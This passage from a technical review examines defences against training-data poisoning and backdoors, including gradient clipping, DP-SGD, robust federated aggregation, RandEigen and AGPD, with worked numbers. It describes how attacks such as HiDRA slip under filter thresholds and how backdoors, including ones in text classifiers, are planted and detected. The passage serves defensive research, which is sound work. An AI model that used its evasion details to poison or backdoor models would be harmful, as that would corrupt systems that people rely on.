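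Their remedy is to scale all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the average. This would do little against poisoning, because poisoned gradients would keep their full share of the average. Clipping reduces the influence of large gradients on the average's direction, which weakens poison but also harms rare groups.

Later studies disagree about how common the harm is. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues claimed that developers can avoid it by tuning the training settings specifically for DP-SGD. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this claim in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) and found that DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of six datasets. Tuning narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated DP-SGD's effect on it in only one.

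In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network on ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. Differences in performance by age, sex and race were not systematically larger with DP-SGD than without it. This may not hold for every task. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) showed theoretically that pretraining helps small networks less when the new data has very different features.

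### Participants with different data

In federated training, the server sees a participant's average gradient or a longer update, so honest participants can differ even if their individual examples have equally long gradients. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and all pictures have the same features. Every example then has an error length of 0.95. For a participant with equal numbers of pictures from k classes, the average error vector has length

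√(1/k − 1/10)

| Classes held by the participant | Length of the average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 |

An attacker who has pictures of all ten classes and gives them all the same label also has an average error of 0.95, so the attacker's gradient is exactly the same length as that of an honest participant who has only one class.

Honest gradients also point in different directions if participants have data from different classes. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum, a robust aggregator that selects the update closest to its neighbours, may then switch between honest groups or select an attacker's update positioned between them. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) tested several aggregators without attackers. When participants had very different CIFAR-10 data and sent gradients, accuracy fell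 to little better than random guessing (10%) with Krum and three other robust aggregators, but stayed around 80% with ordinary averaging.

Attackers may not stand out even when all participants have similar data. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), all participants drew data from the same distribution, and the attackers flipped labels to do as much harm as possible. With normalised inputs, the attackers' average gradient norm was almost the same as the honest participants'. The paper adds that differing data would make anomalies harder to detect, because honest gradients would vary more. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) treats separating attacks from honest variation as a basic requirement for a defence.

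### How many flagged examples are poisoned?

Even an accurate test can flag mostly clean examples if poison is rare. Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, and a threshold on the gradient norm catches 90% of the poisoned examples but also flags 3% of the clean ones. The threshold would then flag 450 poisoned examples and 2,985 clean ones.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
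| Poisoned | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Clean | 99,500 | 2,985 | 96,515 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,435 | 96,565 |

Only 450 of the 3,435 flagged examples, or about 13%, are poisoned. With r for the poisoned fraction of the data, t for the fraction of poison caught and f for the fraction of clean examples flagged, the share is

r · t / (r · t + (1 − r) · f)

At the same detection rates, the poisoned share of flagged examples would be 61% if 5% of the data were poisoned, but only 1.5% if 0.05% were. For half the flagged examples to be poisoned in the original case, the threshold could flag at most about 0.45% of the clean examples.

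Losing 3% of the clean data overall can mean losing a much larger share of a few groups. Suppose the clean data includes a rare group of 1,000 examples, and the threshold flags 600 of them and about 2.4% of the rest. The threshold could then flag only 3% of clean examples overall, but removing them would remove 60% of the rare group.

Shrinking the gradients instead preserves some of what the network could learn from these examples. Suppose the limit is 1, each flagged poisoned gradient has length 5 and each flagged clean gradient has length 2. The table shows the sum of the lengths in each group, which is the largest combined effect the group could have, reached when all its gradients point the same way.

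| Flagged gradients | No defence | Clipping to length 1 | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 poisoned | 2,250 | 450 | 0 |
| 2,985 clean | 5,970 | 2,985 | 0 |

Clipping removes 80% of the possible effect of the flagged poisoned examples, but only half that of the flagged clean ones. This advantage depends on the poisoned gradients being longer. If they also had length 2, clipping would halve the possible effect of both groups. Neither method affects the 50 poisoned examples below the threshold.

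A filter can also prevent the network from ever learning a rare group. The network doesn't train on the examples the filter discards, so their errors may stay large and the filter may keep discarding them. With clipping, the network can still learn from these examples slowly until their gradients fall below the limit, but it can learn a backdoor in the same way.

A developer could also ask people to check the 3,435 flagged examples before removing any. Reviewers could keep the unusual but correct ones and fix accidental labelling mistakes, but they would probably keep clean-label poisons too.

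## How well do defences that limit or remove large gradients work?

A developer can shorten large gradients or remove them. In published tests, shortening them stopped most attacks that used a single poisoned example, but attacks that used several usually succeeded. Filters that remove gradients far out along the principal direction stopped a wider range of attacks. However, these filters don't measure length, and even when shortening stops an attack, that doesn't prove the poisoned gradients were unusually long.

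### Clipping and DP-SGD

Gradient clipping sets a limit C on the norm of each per-example gradient g and replaces g with

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

A gradient shorter than C stays the same, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. With C = 2, for example, the gradient (3, −4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, −1.6).

DP-SGD adds random noise. At each training step, the computer

1. draws a batch and calculates the gradient of every example in it,
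2. clips each gradient to length C,
3. adds Gaussian noise, in an amount set by a "noise multiplier", and
4. averages the results and updates the parameters.

The noise in DP-SGD hides how much any one person's data contributed. Hong and colleagues ignored this privacy guarantee and used DP-SGD only to make poisoned and clean gradients more alike in length and direction, which they call gradient shaping. They preferred this to removing suspicious examples because some poisons closely resemble clean data.

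Clipping limits how much each poisoned example can change the model in one step. If a fraction ε of a batch is poisoned, the poisoned gradients contribute at most ε · C to the average, where C is the maximum gradient length that clipping allows. In a batch of 100, one gradient of length 50 contributes 0.5 without clipping and 0.04 with C = 4. But 13 such gradients that point the same way contribute 0.52 even after clipping.

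### Results against untargeted attacks

Hong and colleagues tested clipping on linear models trained to distinguish dresses from coats, with 40% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. They measured the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the clean model's accuracy.

| Attack | Drop without clipping | Drop with clipping | Clipping limit | Magnitude ratio without clipping | Magnitude ratio with a limit of 4.0 |
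|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 0.028 | 0.011 | 4.0 | 2.527 | 2.221 |
| Steinhardt, Koh and Liang | 0.178 | 0.217 | 2.0 | 2.497 | 3.645 |

Clipping more than halved the damage from label flipping, but if the clean model classified about 82% of the 2,000 test pictures correctly, the improvement amounts to only roughly 28 pictures. This result also comes from the best of the five clipping limits tested, 4.0. Adding noise made the results worse.

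Clipping can help here by shrinking the gradients from pictures with flipped labels. Suppose every picture has length 10 and the model's error is 0.29 on correctly labelled pictures and 0.71 on flipped ones, as in the earlier idealised case. The gradients then have lengths 2.9 and 7.1. A limit of 4 leaves the gradients from correctly labelled pictures unchanged and cuts those from flipped ones almost in half.

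Against the Steinhardt attack, clipping gradients to 4.0 or 8.0 gave no improvement, and clipping them to 2.0 made the damage worse. Hong and colleagues explain that the model first fits the poison, which consists of thousands of copies of three pictures, and then adjusts only slightly to the clean data. This suggests that clipping can backfire by mostly weakening the clean examples that oppose the poison. For example, if the model fits the copied coat with an error of 0.05, each copy has a gradient of length 0.5, which a limit of 4 leaves unchanged. A clean picture with an error of 0.9 has a gradient of length 9, which the same limit cuts to 4.

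The rise in the magnitude ratio from 2.497 to 3.645 means that the average poisoned gradient became longer relative to the average clean one. With 4,320 poisoned and 10,800 clean examples, the sum of the poisoned gradients went from about 1.0 to 1.46 times the length of the sum of the clean ones. Hong and colleagues instead infer from the rise that the poisoned gradients became smaller, so that "the influence of poisons on the model is less". The poisoned and clean sums may both have shrunk, but the ratio cannot show that, and the attack did no less damage.

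They don't say whether they calculated these ratios before or after clipping. If they calculated them before, the ratios describe gradients that were never applied to the model in full.

### One poisoned example or several

In the targeted experiments, Hong and colleagues trained a model on clean data and then re-trained it on the same data plus clean-label poisons. When the attacker could add only one poisoned example, clipping helped on all three models:

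- On the linear model for shopping records, a limit of 0.1 cut the attack success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, with a relative accuracy drop below 0.1.
- On the small network for FashionMNIST, a limit of 1.0 brought the success rate down to 1.33%, with a relative drop of 0.04.
- On the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.1 cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy.

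A limit as low as 0.1 leaves one example with very little influence, however large its gradient was before clipping. With the learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 100 used for the shopping records, a single poison can directly move the parameters by at most 0.00008 per epoch, or 0.004 over the 50 epochs of re-training.

Hong and colleagues also compared attacks on one target in the shopping records with and without DP-SGD. The average magnitude ratio was 7.46 in a successful attack without DP-SGD and 1.14 in a failed attack under it. The DP-SGD run used a clipping limit of 4.0 and also added noise, with a multiplier of 0.1, so clipping alone may not explain the lower ratio.

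Another of their figures suggests that noise dominated the measurement. The standard deviation of the cosine between poisoned and clean gradients fell from 0.073 to 0.01. A linear model with 100 inputs and 100 classes has about 10,100 parameters, and the cosine between two random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of 1/√10,100, which is also about 0.01. The poisoned and clean gradients may therefore have had similar lengths because both were mostly noise.

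Clipping failed when the attacker could add several poisons. On the linear model, the attack succeeded on at least 94.67% of targets at every clipping limit. Lowering the limit 80-fold, from 8.0 to 0.1, increased the average number of poisons needed only about fivefold, from 1.08 to 5.43. One possible reason is that few poisoned gradients were as long as 8 before clipping. Another is that a low limit also shortens the clean gradients that would otherwise undo the attack.

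Adding noise did stop most of these attacks, but it also made the models much less accurate. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate on the linear model fell to 7.14% and successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost about 75% of its accuracy. A small network lost 61% of its accuracy when the noise was strong enough to reduce attack success to zero. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even though gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient norm of the previous epoch, although this would give up the privacy guarantee.

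### Filtering along the principal direction

Several poisoned examples can together defeat clipping because clipping treats each gradient separately. Filters from robust statistics look for gradients that pull the average in the same direction. Sever, described earlier, does this after training, then removes the suspicious examples and retrains the model. Later filters run at every training step, before the gradients are averaged.

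These filters rely on a link between the average and the variance. By the leverage argument, a poisoned fraction ε that shifts the average by δ must lie, on average, δ/ε from the clean gradients. A group at that distance adds

ε(1 − ε) · (δ/ε)² = (1 − ε) · δ²/ε

to the variance along the direction of the shift. If 5% of the gradients shift the average by 1, they add 19 to the variance. A large shift by a small group therefore always causes a large variance in some direction, and the principal direction is where the variance is greatest.

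The standard filter, as Lee and colleagues describe it, repeats the following steps:

1. Find the principal direction u of the gradients that remain.
2. Calculate how far each gradient gᵢ lies from the mean ḡ along that direction, dᵢ = |(gᵢ − ḡ) · u|.
3. Remove each gradient with probability dᵢ divided by the largest such distance. The farthest gradient always goes, and one near the mean almost always stays.
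4. Stop once the variance along the principal direction is below a fixed threshold.

The filter has to find a new direction in each round because attackers can spread their gradients over several directions.

This method's threshold is a multiple of the variance of clean gradients, which a developer without trusted data cannot easily estimate. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a network with 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) parameters, the full covariance matrix has about 69 billion entries, so practical versions filter each gradient in chunks.

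Choudhary and colleagues' HiDRA attack keeps the variance in every chunk just below the threshold, so the filter stops without removing anything. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5% against these filters, but HiDRA reduced it from over 80% to below 10% in several cases.

### How RandEigen changes the filter

Choudhary and colleagues argued that the heavy computation would be hard to avoid, because a fast filter of this kind would also provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. RandEigen, by Lee and colleagues, uses an approximate direction instead. It multiplies the gradients by a random matrix, which shrinks each of them from d numbers to about 100 · ln d while roughly preserving the distances between them. For 2¹⁸ parameters, that leaves about 1,250 numbers, so the gradients don't need to be split into chunks. The filter then approximates the direction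 of greatest variance by power iteration. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which turns the vector towards that direction.

RandEigen also replaces the fixed threshold. While outliers remain, each round of removal should reduce the variance along the principal direction, so the filter stops when this variance changes by no more than 0.001% from one round to the next. It also stops after 2εn rounds, where n is the number of gradients, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n of them remain.

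The last rule is meant to prevent the filter from discarding too many clean gradients. With 5% corruption, it stops the filter once 75% of the gradients are left. This threshold falls to zero with 20% corruption, the level used in most of the published tests, so the rule offers no protection there.

In the image experiments, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per training step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the older filters and less than 0.01 seconds for an ordinary average.

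### The bias bound

Lee and colleagues prove a limit on the bias, which is the distance between the filtered average and the true average of the clean gradients. If at most 1/12 of the gradients are corrupted and the clean ones are sufficiently well behaved, the expected bias is at most

β · σ, with β = √20 · (2/ε + 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the clean gradients along their principal direction. The limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d, which matters for large networks. For simpler methods, such as taking the median of each parameter, the limit grows with √d.

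The constant β is large, however, and it increases as poison becomes rarer.

| Corrupted fraction | β |
|---|---|
| 1/12 (8.3%) | 116 |
| 5% | 188 |
| 1% | 903 |

At 5% corruption, the theorem only rules out an expected shift of more than 188 standard deviations in a single step. This bound is so large because, in the proof, a gradient is an outlier only if it is at least about 183 standard deviations from the clean average. The bounds that Choudhary and colleagues list for other strong filters are proportional to √ε, so they tighten when there is less poison.

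For the small image networks in the tests, RandEigen's theoretical advantage over simpler methods is slight. The simpler methods' limits are roughly proportional to √(εd), where ε is the corrupted fraction and d is the number of parameters. With 2¹⁸ parameters and 1/12 corruption, this is about 148, ignoring constant factors, compared with 116 for RandEigen. With 2³⁰ parameters, the simpler methods' figure would be about 9,500.

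The random projection weakens the guarantee for small networks too. Lee and colleagues show that each removal probability is within about 0.11 of its exact value, with a failure probability of at most 8/d^0.225 for a network with d parameters. This bound is 7% for 2³⁰ parameters but 48% for 2¹⁸. The experiments are therefore better evidence of RandEigen's usefulness than the theorem is.

### RandEigen's results

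Most of the tests used federated training with 20% malicious participants, well above the 1/12 that the proof allows. The table compares RandEigen against no defence and against a practical version of the standard filter, which uses chunks and a fixed threshold.

| Attack | Data | Measure | No defence | Standard filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding poisoning | SST-2 | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
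| Targeted model poisoning | MNIST | Attack success | 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed-mean attack | MNIST | Accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| HiDRA | MNIST | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HiDRA | Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| HiDRA | SST-2 | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen's clearest advantage is against HiDRA. The standard filter did about as well against most of the other attacks, including two backdoor attacks on image networks. Lee and colleagues report similar results with up to 33% malicious participants, but the defence failed above that level.

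RandEigen defeats HiDRA, but it may not withstand an attacker who knows how it works. HiDRA targets a fixed threshold and separate chunks, neither of which RandEigen has, and none of the attacks tested was tuned to RandEigen's stopping rule.

In two tests of ordinary training on poisoned MNIST data, RandEigen cut the success rate of gradient matching from 87.0% to 4.2% and that of the subpopulation attack from 93.0% to 3.1%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. Without any attack, the filter did not reduce accuracy on the two image datasets but lowered it by about two points on SST-2. These figures are averages, so accuracy could have fallen more for rare groups, whose clean gradients may be outliers too.

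Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RandEigen is not designed for attacks that bias each training step only slightly. They also mention Drupe, an attack whose poisoned examples have internal features that are statistically indistinguishable from those of clean examples. They write that this class of defences would fail if an attacker could make the gradients of poisoned examples indistinguishable too.

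### Detection by direction alone

A detector can also ignore the gradient's length completely. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoored network gives clean and triggered pictures the same label for different reasons. For example, it may label both a clean picture of a plane and a picture of a cat with the trigger as "plane", but changes to different internal features would affect the two predictions.

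To measure this, they use the activation gradient. They take the network's score for the picture's label and calculate how it responds to small changes in the activations (the intermediate outputs) of one layer. Averaging over positions in the picture gives a vector g(x) with one entry per channel of the layer. They then compare it with the vector for a trusted clean picture x₀ with the same label:

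cos θ = g(x) · g(x₀) / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖g(x₀)‖)

Dividing by both lengths means that a gradient 100 times as long gives the same angle.

The detector, AGPD, first trains a network on the untrusted data. It then looks for a class whose gradient directions are unusually spread out, which suggests a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. Within that class, it finds the picture whose direction differs most from the trusted direction. It removes the pictures whose directions are much closer to that picture's than to the trusted one, then repeats the search on the rest.

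In tests with 12 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, AGPD found 96.7% of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it found 99.9% and wrongly flagged 0.14%. When Yuan and colleagues trained new CIFAR-10 networks on the filtered data, the success rates of nine attacks fell below 10%, from between 66% and 99.8%.

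In a comparison with AGPD, a method that projects the network's internal features onto their principal direction found only 11% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures on average. In most of these tests, poisoned pictures made up 10% of the dataset and therefore about half of the pictures with the target label. A group that large is hardly an outlier within its class, but its gradients can still differ in direction from that of a trusted picture.

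AGPD needs at least one trusted picture per class, and the main tests used ten. Yuan and colleagues designed a clean-label attack that blends a faint trigger into pictures from the target class. The basic version of AGPD found none of these poisons, even when the trigger was strong enough for the attack to succeed 88% of the time. An extended version, which compares each picture with 200 extreme pictures instead of one, found nearly all of them. With a fainter trigger, which worked 51% of the time, the extended version also flagged 11% of the clean pictures.

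In another test, they added 1,000 accidentally mislabelled pictures to the target class. AGPD removed many of these along with the poisoned pictures, so gradient direction does not reliably distinguish accidental mislabelling from attacks either.

Activation gradients are gradients of a score rather than of the loss, unlike the gradients that update the parameters, so they don't vanish when the network fits an example well. This is probably why AGPD works on a fully trained network, where most poisoned examples should have small training gradients. The tests covered only backdoors, so they don't show whether the same approach would find untargeted poison or targeted poison without a trigger.

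### Does success show that the poisoned gradients were long?

Clipping large gradients can stop an attack even when the poisoned gradients are not large, so its success does not prove that they were.

In one experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a linear model on the shopping records and then re-trained it on poisoned data. In some runs, they used the clipping and noise of DP-SGD in only one of the two stages.

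| DP-SGD in use | Attack success, one poison | Attack success, several poisons | Average number of poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 46.6% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Re-training on poisoned data only | 17.8% | 61.6% | 2.47 |
| First training on clean data only | 16.7% | 100% | 3.47 |

Against a single poison, using DP-SGD only during the first training protected the model about as well as using it only during re-training. The protection from the first training must have come from a difference in the model, because DP-SGD was off by the time the poison arrived and nothing limited the poisoned gradient. Hong and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD makes a model more confident near its decision boundary, so the attacker has to move the parameters further. They base this on a small two-dimensional dataset.

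Clipping can also stop an attack by slowing down training, as it may have done with the text classifiers described earlier. This is a less likely explanation for the label-flipping result, because Hong and colleagues used a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so shortening all the gradients by the same factor would hardly slow training. The improvement, though only about 28 test pictures, therefore suggests that clipping shortened the gradients of flipped examples more than those of clean ones.

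Mathematical guarantees for clipping hold whether poisoned gradients are longer or shorter than clean ones. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could cause by changing up to n examples per batch. If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the method requires clipping, because a single unclipped gradient could have any length. When each gradient is clipped to a maximum length κ, n poisoned gradients in a batch of b examples can contribute at most nκ/b to the average.

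Such guarantees are still loose. Sosnin and colleagues assume the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve, so useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. They fine-tuned a network to recognise a new disease class in retinal scans. If an attacker could mislabel 600 of the 6,000 scans in each batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the accuracy before fine-tuning.

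RandEigen's success is even weaker evidence about gradient length. Lee and colleagues call it a "norm-bounding" defence, but it bounds the norm of the bias in the average, not the norm of each gradient, and the gradients it removes may have ordinary lengths. The results tables also give only accuracy, attack success and running time, so they don't show how many of the removed gradients were poisoned.

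A failed defence also doesn't prove that the poisoned gradients were small. If an attacker uses several poisons, each poison's gradient could be an outlier that clipping shrinks, but the sum of the clipped gradients could still be large enough for the attack to succeed.

Two training runs could separate these explanations. In the first, the developer would clip each gradient as usual. In the second, they would instead multiply all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, chosen to make the average update as short as in the first run. If both runs stopped the attack equally well, slower training would be enough to explain why clipping works. If only clipping stopped it, the poisoned gradients were probably longer than the clean ones, which the developer could check by counting how many of each exceeded the limit.

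The developer could test whether a filter relies on differences in gradient length by rescaling every gradient to length 1 before searching for the principal direction. If the filter still stopped the attack, it would not have needed those differences.
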